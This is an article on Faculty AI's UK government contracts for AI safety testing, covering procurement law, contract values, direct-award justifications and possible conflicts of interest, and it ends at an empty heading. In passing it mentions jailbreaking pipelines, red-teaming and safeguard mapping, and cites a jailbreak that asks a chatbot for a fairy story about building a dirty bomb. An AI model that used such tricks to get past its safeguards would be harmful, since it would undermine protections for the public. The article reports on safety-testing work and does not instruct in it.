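# Faculty AI's contracts with the UK government and its AI Safety Institute

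## Faculty, the AI Safety Institute and the rules for awarding contracts

Faculty Science Limited is a London artificial intelligence (AI) consultancy. It trades as Faculty, and newspapers often call it Faculty AI. Between 2023 and 2025 the British government paid the company to research and test the risks of the most advanced AI models, first for the Frontier AI Taskforce and then for the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which grew out of it. Faculty has many other public clients, including the National Health Service, the Home Office and the armed forces. Critics have argued that this other business conflicted with its safety work, and that its political connections, which go back to data work for the Vote Leave campaign in the 2016 Brexit referendum, helped it win public money. Both arguments depend partly on what kind of company Faculty is, what the government needed from it, and how much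 British public bodies have to disclose when they choose a supplier.

### The company

Marc Warner and Angie Ma, both physics researchers, founded Faculty in 2014 with Andrew Brookes, a software engineer who had worked at the asset manager BlackRock and the online grocer Ocado. Its legal name was Advanced Skills Initiative Limited until 4 February 2019, according to the official register, Companies House's *Company Overview for FACULTY SCIENCE LIMITED (08873131)*, but customers knew it as ASI Data Science. It began with a fellowship that taught people with doctorates to use AI outside universities. By the time Warner announced the new name, in Faculty's *hello world* (2019), it had added strategy advice, training, a software platform and a research programme on AI safety. Warner gave no details of that programme, but the company was advertising safety research four years before the government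 began to buy it.

Faculty earns its money by advising clients, writing software for them and reselling other companies' models. In *AI firm with government ties is developing military drone tech*, a Guardian article, Jolly (2025) contrasted it with OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which develop models. Faculty resells models, notably OpenAI's, and advises government and industry on their use. Jolly's statement that Faculty does not develop models itself is right about frontier models, the large general-purpose systems that AISI tests, but would be too strong as a description of all the company's technical work. In its supplier profile for one government purchasing scheme, Digital Marketplace's *FACULTY SCIENCE LIMITED*, the company lists custom software development alongside strategy and advice, and claims more than 100 AI projects across government. It also has a product called Frontier,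 which is a tool for combining a business's data to help managers make decisions, rather than a frontier model.

Faculty used its tie to OpenAI as a selling point. In *Faculty Science Ltd*, a profile for the defence industry's trade body, ADS Group, the company calls itself OpenAI's only technical partner and names the military's Strategic Command and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as clients. The profile is undated, so it doesn't show how long any such exclusive status lasted.

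Faculty grew quickly in these years. Its sales were about £32m in the year to March 2024, when the Taskforce started work, so a contract bringing in £1m a year would have made up about 3% of sales. The following year, sales rose by 29% to £41.7m. Over the same twelve months, the number of employees rose from 306 to 372 and cash in the bank fell by £5.1m to just under £12m, according to Endole's company data listing, *Faculty Science Limited*. Consultancy.uk's *Accenture swoops for UK start-up Faculty amid AI services pivot* (2026) puts the pre-tax loss that year at £3.8m and the total invested in the company at more than £40m.

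On 6 January 2026, the consultancy Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, and about 400 people were to move to Accenture, as Bloomberg Law's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026) reported. Accenture (2026) announced on 16 March that it had completed the purchase. Warner remained Faculty's chief executive, but also became Accenture's chief technology officer and joined its global management committee.

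Press reports value the deal at more than $1bn (about £740m), but neither company has confirmed a price. According to Consultancy.uk, the figure originated with the Financial Times, which got it from two of Faculty's investors, Apax Digital and Mercuri. Investors are well placed to know what a buyer paid, but they also gain from a reputation for backing billion-dollar companies, so the figure is best treated as a claim by interested parties. The sale came after the contracts of 2023 to 2025, so Faculty was a venture-backed firm with its own shareholders when it tested models for the government under them.

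### From Taskforce to AI Security Institute

The government body that hired Faculty changed its name three times in less than two years. Rishi Sunak's government created it in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the unit that had bought Covid-19 vaccines, and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. At a Downing Street meeting in May 2023, Sunak persuaded the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to let the Taskforce examine their new models before release. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that officials then asked for the models' weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, but the companies refused. It says the two sides settled for testing through a chat interface, and the companies promised not to keep logs of the tests.

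In November 2023, the month Britain hosted the first international AI Safety Summit, Sunak turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. It had £100m of public money, roughly ten times the budget of its American counterpart. Its staff tested whether models could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, whether they could act on their own over many steps, how easily a user could remove their safety features, and whether they could manipulate people. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before public launch.

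A new unit with that remit had strong reasons to hire outside firms. It had a few months to build a testing programme before the summit, and most experts in the field worked for the companies whose models it wanted to test. The civil service also pays less than those companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) mention this handicap in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, although they praise the institute's recruitment. The Taskforce explained in its first progress report, in September 2023, that it did not have to start from scratch to lead on AI safety, and it announced partnerships with several specialist organisations. Consultants could start sooner than recruits and bring skills that the unit needed for only one set of tests.

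Two features of the institute make its contractors' work hard to judge from outside. It has no legal power to compel a company to hand over a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so it depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests. It also often does not publish its test results or disclose whether a company acted on them, which TIME reports is for reasons of security and intellectual property.

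AISI last changed its name on 14 February 2025, when Peter Kyle, then Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, announced at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute, keeping the same initials. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Other parts of the department would deal with bias and freedom of speech. Kyle also gave the institute a new team to work with the Home Office on criminal misuse.

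When Faculty's contracts began, the Taskforce and then AISI were part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). On 22 July 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced that the government would divide DSIT's functions among other departments and move the institute to the Cabinet Office. By November, the government's web page for the institute, *AI Security Institute*, listed it as part of the Cabinet Office. At the end of that month, the institute's separate website still placed it in DSIT, in the footer below *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). The July announcement and the government page agree, and a footer is easily left out of date, so the institute was part of the Cabinet Office in late 2026. Anyone searching for the contracts still has to look under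 DSIT, which signed them.

### How a contract is awarded and published

The Public Contracts Regulations 2015 governed most purchases by central government in this period. A department first had to estimate the contract's cost over its whole life, including value added tax and any options to extend. If a services contract was below a threshold (£138,760 in 2022 and 2023, £139,688 in 2024 and 2025), the department could approach a single firm, subject to its own internal rules. Above the threshold, it normally held an open competition. It advertised the work, scored the bids against criteria published in advance, told losing bidders why they had lost, and waited at least ten days before signing so that they could go to court.

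That takes months, and departments often use a quicker route: an order, or call-off, under an arrangement that suppliers have already joined. Some of these arrangements are frameworks, with a list of suppliers that closes once the framework starts. A department may sometimes place an order with one firm on the list without a further contest, if the framework's terms allow it. For AI there was also RM6200, a "dynamic purchasing system" that the Crown Commercial Service, the government's central buying agency, opened in 2020. It worked like this:

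1. A supplier could apply to join at any time, and the agency had to admit every applicant that met the entry conditions.
2. A department with a job in mind used filters, such as the type of AI service, to produce a shortlist of members.
3. It invited everyone on that shortlist to bid, and normally gave them at least ten days.
4. It scored the bids and signed an order with the winner.

The regulations did not allow a department to skip the third step and pick a member itself. A contract notice that cites RM6200 is therefore evidence that other firms had the chance to bid. It is weaker evidence of real competition, because narrow filters leave few firms on the shortlist and those firms may not reply. The maximum value set for a whole purchasing system or framework is also weak evidence about any one member, because it covers all the orders that departments might place with all suppliers.

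For contracts above the threshold, the department had to send an award notice within thirty days of signing to Find a Tender, the official website for larger contracts, though it could group orders under a dynamic purchasing system into quarterly batches. It also had to publish an entry within "a reasonable time" on Contracts Finder, an older site that covers contracts from about £12,000.

The notices have to contain fairly little information. A Contracts Finder notice must give the supplier's name, the contract's date and value, and whether the supplier is a small business or a charity. A Find a Tender notice must also give a description of the work, the procedure, the number of bids and, for a direct award, the legal justification. Under government policy, departments should also attach the contract itself, but they may black out parts of it. They may also leave details out of a notice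 if publishing them would harm commercial interests, law enforcement or the wider public interest.

No rule required a notice to include the losing bidders' names, the consultants' daily rates, the results of the work or any safeguards against a conflict of interest. The department had to write an internal report on each larger procurement, including any conflicts it had detected and what it had done about them, but it did not have to publish the report. So when a notice doesn't mention conflicts, a reader cannot tell whether the department ignored the subject or dealt with it. The published value is the amount that the department expected or allowed itself to spend. The payments themselves appear, if anywhere, in the monthly lists that departments publish of spending above £25,000.

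### Direct award under Regulation 32

A department could also skip competition altogether. The regulations call this the negotiated procedure without prior publication, and most people call it a direct award. Above the threshold it was lawful only on grounds listed in Regulation 32. The ground that bears on Faculty's contracts is Regulation 32(2)(b)(ii), which applies where "competition is absent for technical reasons". It has several conditions, and a department had to meet all of them:

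- Only one particular supplier can provide the services.
- The reason for this is technical.
- No reasonable alternative or substitute exists.
- The lack of competition does not result from "an artificial narrowing down of the parameters of the procurement".

This test is hard to meet. The European directive behind the regulations gives as examples a job that other firms would find nearly impossible to do to the required standard, and one that needs know-how or tools that only one firm has. Courts read such exceptions narrowly and expect the public body to prove that its case fits. Suppose a department wants to know whether a chatbot can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. It would not be enough that one consultancy had done similar work well or could start immediately. The department would need grounds for believing that no other firm could do the job, and it could not create those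 grounds by writing its specification around one firm's methods.

Regulation 32(2)(c) provides a separate ground for urgent contracts. The urgency must be extreme, it must come from events the department could not have foreseen, and the department must not have caused it. A deadline that ministers set themselves, such as the date of a summit, would be hard to justify on this ground.

Enforcement depended largely on rivals. A firm that believed it could have done the work generally had thirty days to start a legal challenge, counted from when it knew or should have known of the grounds for one. A department could reduce its risk by publishing a voluntary notice that it intended to make a direct award, then waiting ten days before signing. If it did not, competitors might first learn of the award from the award notice, after the work had begun. So the absence of a challenge is poor evidence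 that a direct award met the test, particularly in a small field where the likely challengers hope to work for the same department.

The Procurement Act 2023 replaced the 2015 regulations for procurements that began on or after 24 February 2025. Older contracts, and orders placed under older purchasing systems, stayed under the old rules. The Act still allows direct awards on technical grounds, but it makes the advance notice compulsory in most cases. It also requires public bodies to prepare a conflicts assessment for each procurement it covers.

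## The contracts with the Taskforce and the Institute, and what they were worth

DSIT published notices for three contracts under which Faculty worked for the Taskforce and later for AISI. Their values add up to £1,840,430.

| Dates | Value | Per week | Award | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 September to 3 November 2023 | £487,325 | about £58,000 | Direct award | AI safety research, not further described |
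| 11 January to 11 April 2024 | £1,054,475 | about £81,000 | Direct award | Multimodal models, jailbreaking, biological data, spear-phishing |
| 11 November 2024 to 31 March 2025 | £298,630 | about £15,000 | Call-off | Mapping the attack surfaces and safeguards of selected closed-source systems |

The weekly figures are each contract's value divided by its length. They give only a rough idea of the size of Faculty's team, because DSIT didn't publish staff numbers or daily rates. If a consultant cost £1,200 a day, a plausible rate, the second contract would have paid for 13 or 14 people working full time for three months, or fewer if some of the money went on computing. The first two contracts together came to nearly 5% of Faculty's sales in the year to March 2024, and the third came to less than 1% of sales the following year.

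### What the department bought

The first contract ended on 3 November 2023, the day after the AI Safety Summit. DSIT's entry on Contracts Finder (2023), published halfway through the contract, links to the government's introduction to the summit, so Faculty was probably helping to prepare for it. DSIT described the research in one line, "Link to a unique capability Faculty have", both there and in the longer Find Tender notice, *AI Safety Research Services*. Neither notice identifies the capability, so an outsider cannot tell which models or risks Faculty worked on.

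For the second contract, DSIT listed four subjects on Contracts Finder (2024): multimodal models, a jailbreaking "pipeline", spear-phishing and "bio data obfuscation". Multimodal models handle images or sound as well as text. Jailbreaking means getting a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, and a pipeline for it is presumably software that runs many such attempts. Spear-phishing is fraud using messages written for one particular victim. "Bio data obfuscation" suggests disguising or hiding biological information, but DSIT did not explain whether Faculty would study this as a protection or as a threat.

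Officials filled in the other notice for this contract, on Find a Tender (2024), carelessly. They typed the price where the title should be. They named the buyer as the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy, which the government had abolished eleven months earlier, and dated the contract 16 January, five days after the start date on Contracts Finder. They also classed Faculty as a small or medium-sized business on one site and not on the other. A single ticked box in such a notice is therefore weak evidence, and anyone searching by title or buyer could easily miss this contract, which is the largest of the three.

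The third contract was for AISI's Safeguards team, which was building threat models, or structured accounts of how an attacker might get past an AI system's defences. According to Contracts Finder (2024), the team wanted a partner to map where and how someone could attack certain closed-source systems (those whose developers keep the weights private) and what protections they had. The order form, also on Contracts Finder (2024), cites the purchasing system RM6200 and names two subcontractors, Blacksmiths Group and Tulpa. DSIT did not publish the number of bids.

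DSIT awarded the third contract at £298,630 but also gave its value as a range of £298,000 to £900,000, without explaining the upper figure. If that figure allowed for extensions, and the contract had reached it, the three contracts would have been worth about £2.44m in total.

DSIT recorded no amendment to any of the three contracts. This is some evidence that there were none, because the department did record changes to other AISI contracts at the time. In April 2024 it edited an entry on Contracts Finder (2024) to raise the value of a contract with Pattern Labs, an American AI security company, from £195,434 to £293,151. The increase was exactly 50%, the most the regulations usually allowed for extra services from the same supplier.

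An order form between DSIT and Faculty, dated 20 December 2024 and published on Contracts Finder (2024), might add to the total. DSIT redacted much of the form, including the price, the subject and the dates of the work. The order was for three months, with an option for three more, and required weekly meetings and progress reports. AISI would own the intellectual property, which Faculty could reuse if it told AISI first and AISI had no reasonable ground to refuse.

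This order could be a fourth contract, but it is more probably the second one with the wrong year typed in. The initial length is the same, and 20 December 2023 would fall three weeks before the second contract began. The third contract's order form includes the schedule that would normally contain the supplier's tender, but this form leaves it out, as one would expect if officials had borrowed the RM6200 template for a direct award. The evidence is not conclusive, and the order cannot be added to the total without a price, so £1,840,430 is best read as a minimum.

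All these documents describe what DSIT ordered. They contain no results, and nothing about how AISI used Faculty's work.

### Could only Faculty have done it?

DSIT justified both direct awards on the technical ground in Regulation 32, using the same sentence: "The services can only be supplied by Faculty owing to technical reasons." Each notice records that DSIT received one tender, but that doesn't show whether other companies could have supplied the services, since DSIT had not advertised the work and nobody else could have bid.

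In both notices, officials also selected the option stating that the purchase "falls outside the scope of application of the regulations", but explained it by citing one of those regulations. This is odd because a purchase outside the regulations would not need an exemption from them. The regulations did not cover some research contracts, such as those whose results the buyer did not keep purely for its own use, but DSIT did not claim that exception.

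The most likely explanation is that DSIT chose the "outside the regulations" option out of habit. It chose the same option in Find a Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025), for a contract that attracted 18 bids. The form also had an option for work that only one supplier can do, which DSIT used when it paid the French organisation SaferAI £63,543 to review AISI's risk assessment methods (Find a Tender, 2025). So choosing "outside the regulations" doesn't show that the rules didn't apply or that there was no competition. DSIT's legal case for a direct award to Faculty rests on the sentence about technical reasons.

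That sentence turns out to be a stock one. Between January and March 2024, DSIT used it for four other AISI suppliers, changing only the name:

- Trail of Bits, an American security company, received £255,600 under Find Tender's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024). Guardrails are the protections that jailbreaking tries to defeat.
- FutureHouse, a San Francisco research organisation, received £235,084 to test models that use biology tools, according to Find a Tender (2024).
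- Pattern Labs won the contract that DSIT later enlarged. In Find Tender's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024), the department described it as covering cyber tests and the analysis of safeguards.
- Turing Innovations, a subsidiary of the Alan Turing Institute, received £160,750 for human experts to attack models and look for weaknesses. DSIT published Find Tender's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* after a change to the contract took it over the threshold.

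The department has a reasonable case. The field was small, AISI was a few months old, and each of these organisations may have had a tool or a group of specialists that the others lacked. DSIT also went to American suppliers for three of the four, which would have been unlikely if it were using the technical ground just to favour a familiar London firm.

But the subjects overlap considerably. At about the time DSIT declared Faculty the only possible supplier of its jailbreaking research, it was paying three other organisations to examine how well models' protections held up, and a fourth to work on biology. Perhaps no other firm could cover all four of Faculty's subjects. In that case DSIT would have had to show that combining them in a single contract did not artificially restrict competition, but it published nothing showing this.

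The department soon invited bids for similar work, under a contract to devise new attacks on frontier AI systems and protections against them. Bidding closed on 6 June 2024, eight weeks after Faculty's second contract ended. Pattern Labs won the contract, at £459,875, according to Contracts Finder (2024). On the same day, the company won another, for tests of models' cyber abilities, which DSIT listed on Contracts Finder (2024) at £459,000. The two entries have the same dates and almost the same price, but different reference numbers, bidding deadlines and descriptions, so they appear to be separate contracts. Faculty's third contract, for work close to the jailbreaking research, also went through a purchasing system open to rivals.

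A year later, in July 2025, the research organisation Rethink Priorities won the contest with 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations. The contract was initially worth £2.5m, and up to £5m in all, to study and test models' cyber abilities and their ability to act on their own. DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. The contest of June 2024 is better evidence that DSIT could have found other candidates, because it is much closer in time and subject to Faculty's second contract. The field grew a lot in the two years after the award of September 2023, and some of the 2025 bidders may not have been able to do the work earlier.

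Judging by what DSIT published, its claim about the second contract looks weak. Its claim about the first can't be checked, because the unique capability isn't publicly known. Computing's *Faculty AI wins £3m education contract for 'content store'* reported that officials justified choosing Faculty without competition by saying no other company had the expertise to test frontier systems, and that some people doubted this. If officials wrote a file note in 2023 comparing Faculty with two or three alternatives, it would do much to settle the matter.

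### How Faculty compared with other suppliers

Faculty was a large supplier to AISI early on, but others later won larger contracts. Its contract made up more than half the value of the five sole-supplier awards of January to March 2024, even counting the increase to Pattern Labs' award. Faculty's three contracts come to £1.84m, against about £1.21m for Pattern Labs' three. In December 2024, DSIT appointed the consultancy Capgemini as AISI's "Strategic Business Partner" for £1,875,000, slightly more than Faculty's total, under a contract that ran for less than fifteen weeks, according to Contracts Finder (2025). In August 2025, the research company Prolific won a £5m contract, against one other bidder, to recruit and pay volunteers for AISI's studies of how AI affects people, according to Find a Tender (2025).

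Public bodies across Britain also commonly award AI contracts without competition. Good Law Project's *Public bodies hand out AI deals for £500m without competition* (2026) used data from the procurement firm Sell to State to count more than 280 such deals, worth over £500m, since Labour took office in July 2024. It counted another 42 with only limited competition. The law did not require a tender for 60% of the contracts in the data. The count also depends on words such as "AI" and "LLM" in the contract descriptions. Good Law Project calls it conservative because it misses some AI contracts, including one worth £240m between the data company Palantir and the Ministry of Defence. A keyword search can also include contracts that are only partly about AI, such as the largest deal in the data, which is for training civil servants in several topics.

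The count doesn't include the three contracts in the table. Both direct awards came before Labour took office. DSIT placed the third contract as an order under an agreement with pre-approved suppliers, and Sell to State's figures leave out such orders. Good Law Project's work makes Faculty's direct awards look less unusual, but it can't show whether they were lawful.

### Why the totals for Faculty's public work differ

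Published totals for all of Faculty's public contracts range from £11.2m to £1.6bn, partly because of double counting. DSIT published two entries for the £298,630 contract on Contracts Finder on 13 November 2024. The earlier one, Contracts Finder (2024), gives the top of the range as £600,000 and the supplier as "Faculty". DSIT then replaced it with the entry that has the £900,000 figure and the full company name, but the old one is still online. The two direct awards each have a notice on both official sites. Adding up all six notices gives £3,680,860, double the correct total for the three contracts. Other Faculty contracts may also be double counted. BidStats' *Faculty Science*, a page on a website that collects procurement notices, lists 12 award notices in a year but only 10 different titles.

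The totals also cover different periods. *Outside the system* (Colbert, 2021), a Byline Times investigation, found 20 contracts since 2018 worth £11.2m. Faculty had won £9.2m of that in the latest year, during the pandemic. The health department was its biggest customer, at £3.8m, followed by the Home Office at just over £3m. In early 2025, Morning Star's *Concerns over tech consultancy with NHS contracts simultaneously developing drone AI* gave a total of "at least £26.6 million". It cited official disclosures but did not state the period. In late 2024, Computing had reported about £45m over three years, without explaining how it reached that figure.

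Computing's figure is at least possible, because it works out at £15m a year, or between a third and a half of Faculty's annual sales in the two years to March 2025. It may include optional extensions that the Morning Star's figure leaves out, but neither published enough detail to check.

In November 2024, DSIT published a notice for a £2,344,378 contract with Faculty for a platform to monitor disinformation. The contract was separate from Faculty's AISI work and worth more than all of it. The minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that it had begun in February 2024, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Faculty* (2025). Because the notice was published months later, anyone adding up Faculty's contracts in the summer of 2024 would have missed it.

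The £1.6bn figure comes from Consolidate, a website that lists companies' government contracts and political donations. It attributes 37 contracts to Faculty, worth £1,624,998,438 in total. About 98.5% of that falls in 2020 and 2022, and the other years add up to just under £24m. Faculty cannot have earned close to £1bn from contracts signed in 2022, because that is about thirty times its sales in the year to March 2024.

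The obvious explanation is that the website credited Faculty with the ceilings of whole frameworks. Find Tender's *Big Data & Analytics* (2022), for example, gives a value of £2bn for a framework with 29 suppliers in its main section alone, and the Crown Commercial Service warned them that it could not guarantee any of them business. Faculty is one of the suppliers, according to the Crown Commercial Service's page on the company. Consolidate's total can't include this entire ceiling, because the ceiling is larger than the total. The entries for 2020 and 2022 probably come from similar arrangements, but this is an inference.

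### Contracts since the AISI work

Faculty's later public contracts are mostly larger than its AISI ones. In October 2024, the Department for Education awarded it £3m to build a "content store" of curriculum material and pupils' assessments that other companies could use to develop AI tools for marking and lesson planning. On 1 September 2025, the Home Office hired it to help build central AI infrastructure for the department until August 2027. The Home Office's entry on Contracts Finder (2025) lists widely different values for this contract, with an award of £600,000, a maximum of about £3m for the first year, and £6m with all the extensions.

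In August 2025 Faculty also won a two-year, £1.5m contract for trial AI services to support the "EU reset", the Labour government's policy of closer relations with the European Union. The buyer's address on Contracts Finder (2025) is the environment department's London headquarters.

The housing ministry's contract is the largest of these recent awards, at £4.5m for technical work on its AI pilot projects from 7 January to 6 July 2026 (Contracts Finder, 2026). That is nearly two and a half times the combined value of the three AISI contracts. The ministry made the award the day after Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, but bidding had closed in October. All three of these recent awards were call-offs. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research, planned to go back to a direct award. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* listed £140,000 for Faculty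 to help build AI tools from April 2026.

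## Whether Faculty's other business conflicted with its safety work

While Faculty was helping AISI to find weaknesses in AI models, it was reselling OpenAI's models and writing software for the armed forces. Jolly's Guardian article of 7 January 2025 reported these activities together and quoted two critics. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law at the University of Bristol, said Faculty had to explain how it kept its advice to AISI unbiased and how it avoided exploiting what it learned there. Natalie Bennett, a Green member of the House of Lords, objected that one company was winning many government AI contracts while doing safety work with the developers of large language models. Jolly also cited an earlier Politico report in which experts raised a possible conflict of interest.

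The critics were describing an organisational conflict of interest, in which a supplier's other business could bias its work for a client or benefit from what it learns there. Faculty could have been too lenient with AI companies that were its partners, used knowledge from inside AISI to win other business, or advised the government in ways that helped the markets it sold in. No published evidence shows that it did any of these things, but Faculty and the government did not address most of the risk in their replies.

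The Guardian's article disclosed that the newspaper's owner, the Scott Trust, had invested in Mercuri (formerly GMG Ventures), a venture capital firm with a minority stake in Faculty. A critical story was more likely to hurt that investment than help it, so the stake is no reason to discount the article.

### The drone work

The drone story is based on a press release from Hadean (2023), a British company that builds military simulations. Hadean published it on 27 November 2023, between Faculty's first two contracts, so DSIT could have read about the drone work before awarding the second.

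According to the release, Faculty had experience of "developing and deploying AI models onto UAVs", or drones. Hadean would supply a simulated environment for training and testing such models where real data was scarce. The two companies wanted to work on identifying subjects, tracking moving objects and "exploring autonomous swarming". The release is good evidence that Faculty had put AI on drones, but it mentions no customer, price or finished product, so it is not good evidence that the partnership built anything.

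Jolly understood that Faculty's work with Hadean did not include weapons targeting, so it isn't evidence of work on weapons. Faculty would not tell Jolly whether it was working on drones that could use lethal force, citing confidentiality agreements. It said that it had rigorous ethics policies and followed the Ministry of Defence's ethical guidelines. That answers a charge of irresponsible defence work, but a company can follow military guidelines and still have a conflict when it tests chatbots for AISI.

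Faculty's head of defence, Andrew van der Lem, responded two months later in Coulter's *Faculty AI’s defence chief on the promise and perils of military tech* (2025), an interview for the technology news site Sifted. He said many people who got in touch had "treated it as an advert" for a British company protecting Britain. Faculty worked only with countries allied with the UK, and employees could opt out of defence projects, and dozens did. Neither his comment nor these policies concerned AISI.

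Coulter said in the interview that the defence team had grown from nothing in 2021 to about 70 people, more than a fifth of the company. Seventy people would be nearer 18% of the 400 employees that Coulter mentions elsewhere in the article. The team had about five times as many people as the 13 or 14 that the largest AISI contract might have paid for.

### Leniency towards OpenAI

Faculty's relationship with OpenAI raises a more direct problem than the drones, because AISI existed to test models like OpenAI's. Hadean called Faculty OpenAI's "first implementation partner", meaning roughly that it helped customers use OpenAI's models. Faculty's trade-body profile made the stronger claim that it was the only technical partner. The financial terms aren't public, so outsiders can't tell how much of Faculty's income depended on OpenAI.

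Jolly reported that Faculty had also tested OpenAI's o1 reasoning model before its release. OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024, four days before bidding closed for Faculty's third AISI contract, and the full model on 5 December, while that contract was running. Faculty was therefore probably working with OpenAI within a few months of the contract, whichever version it tested.

Under the contract, Faculty was to map the defences of selected closed-source systems, which brought it closer to judging its partner than the article suggested. Jolly described the contract as a survey of how people use large language models for crime and other undesirable behaviour, but in the notice on Contracts Finder (2024) that phrase describes the misuse that AISI's threat models were meant to cover. According to the earlier notice that this one replaced, also on Contracts Finder (2024), the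 work would also enrich AISI's classifications of safeguards and attacks.

Identifying weak points in particular products reflects badly on the companies that make them, whereas a general survey of AI-assisted crime need not reflect badly on any one company. DSIT didn't publish which systems AISI had selected, but they probably included OpenAI's models, since OpenAI was one of a handful of leading closed-source developers.

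The government had already answered part of this charge by saying that Faculty was "not conflicted through the development of their own model". If Google tested models for AISI, it would have a reason to pass its own and fail its rivals', whereas Faculty had no frontier model to protect. But Faculty earned money when customers chose OpenAI's models and needed OpenAI's goodwill to remain a partner, so it still had a reason to favour OpenAI's models in safety tests. When Jolly asked about the matter, DSIT declined to discuss individual contracts.

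Faculty also had reasons to be strict. It sold itself as an expert in safety, and would have looked foolish if AISI's staff or another contractor had found a serious weakness that it had missed. A developer that arranges tests before a release usually wants to hear about faults while it can still fix them. A conflict is more likely afterwards, if the developer would prefer to keep an embarrassing result private.

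Faculty was not the only Taskforce partner that had tested a model with OpenAI. ARC Evals, which IT Security Guru (2023) lists as a partner, had examined GPT-4 before its release. The Taskforce would have had few experts left if it had ruled out everyone who had worked with a developer. But ARC Evals was a non-profit project that didn't resell OpenAI's products, so Faculty had a commercial interest that ARC Evals lacked.

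Coulter reports that by March 2025 Faculty had also partnered with Mistral, a French model developer, and that each had agreed to help introduce the other to potential clients in its own market. This made Faculty less dependent on OpenAI, but also gave it a reason to avoid offending a second developer.

Proving that Faculty was lenient would require comparing its reports on OpenAI's models with other testers' reports on the same models, or seeing drafts in which Faculty had softened its findings. None of these documents is public. The closest evidence covers the institute as a whole, which has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). That suggests the institute isn't generally lenient, but it doesn't distinguish the contractors' work from the staff's.

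The Star also reports that Ian Hogarth, a co-founder of the institute, sold a stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Faculty could not have ended its partnership as easily, but AISI could have kept Faculty away from OpenAI's models or had a second team repeat Faculty's tests. It may have done so, but there is no public record of it. In January 2025, TIME presented the institute as a place for research away from the industry's conflicts of interest. That fairly describes civil servants who have left the industry, but it is less accurate for Faculty, which still works in it.

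### Using what it learned at AISI

Faculty would have learned commercially useful things at AISI even if everyone behaved properly. Its consultants could have found out which attacks worked, how the institute ran its tests and what it might buy next. That knowledge would help a company sell testing to developers, advise businesses on security or write a better bid for the next government contract.

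The redacted order form dated 20 December 2024 let Faculty reuse intellectual property from the work unless AISI reasonably objected, so some commercial use would have been legitimate. Such terms are often sensible, because a supplier that can reuse its software may charge less for writing it. Neither Faculty nor AISI has published what Faculty asked to reuse or what AISI agreed to.

A confidentiality clause can stop a consultant from passing on a report, but it can't stop someone who has spent three months jailbreaking models from using that skill on the next job. Clients who worry about this can insist on separate teams, or on a waiting period before staff move to related work. Faculty's opt-out for defence projects lets employees avoid defence work, but it doesn't stop anyone from doing both defence and safety work.

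Van der Lem's interview with Coulter shows how close Faculty's defence work was to its safety work. Van der Lem, the head of the defence business, said that nobody should be able to jailbreak a chatbot by asking for a fairy story about building a dirty bomb. Other people at Faculty had studied the same problem for AISI. The trick was already well known, so the remark doesn't suggest a leak.

The published terms of the third contract include fewer security provisions than those of another Faculty contract under the same purchasing system. The health department hired Faculty in 2023 to build a platform for AI tools that read medical scans. The Department of Health and Social Care's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)* (2023) includes optional schedules on security, background checks and secret matters. The AI Safety Institute's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and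 Order Schedules)* (2024) lists none of the three, although Faculty was to map weaknesses in advanced AI systems. The comparison is imperfect because a platform for patients' scans needs unusual protection, and officials may have put security requirements in AISI's specification, which is missing from the published file.

Faculty replied that it had worked on AI safety for a decade. This is partly documented, as Warner mentioned a safety research programme in 2019. Experience is a good reason to hire a company, but it doesn't answer Sanchez-Graells's point about exploiting inside knowledge. A company that already sells safety work elsewhere has more opportunities to use what it learns. A product or sales pitch built on AISI's unpublished findings without permission would prove misuse, but no such example has come to light.

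### Advice on markets where Faculty sells

Faculty's work did have a way to reach policymakers. IT Security Guru reported in October 2023 that findings from the Taskforce's three newest partners (Faculty, Advai and Gryphon Scientific) would feed into roundtable discussions with government representatives, leading AI companies, civil society groups and researchers. The new contracts would cover risks around existing safeguards and how AI could improve people's abilities in specialised fields. The article gives more detail than DSIT's own notice, but doesn't show which part of the work was Faculty's.

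Supplying findings for a discussion is very different from writing policy. The published descriptions of Faculty's three contracts do not include recommending what the government should buy or how it should regulate AI. The institute could not make rules for AI companies.

Government policy can create business for Faculty. The Home Office signed its September 2025 contract for help with AI infrastructure partly to meet the ambitions of the Prime Minister's AI Action Plan, according to Contracts Finder. Any AI consultancy stood to gain from that plan, and nothing published shows that Faculty used its position at AISI to influence the plan.

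It is hard to predict which way Faculty's interests would have biased its advice. The company gained as a reseller and consultant if officials thought AI was safe enough to adopt quickly, but it also gained as a safety tester if they thought AI was dangerous enough to need more tests.

The link to defence is weaker. AISI tested general-purpose models and did not approve weapons, so a finding about jailbreaks would have done little to sell software for drones. However, Van der Lem called large language models an "important part of the arsenal of solutions" available to militaries, and The Star reports that the institute works with national security agencies to prepare for emerging threats. Faculty's findings could therefore have reached people who also buy its services. To show that Faculty took advantage of this, critics would need a paper or a minute in which it recommended something it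 stood to profit from, and none has appeared.

### What the law and the contract required

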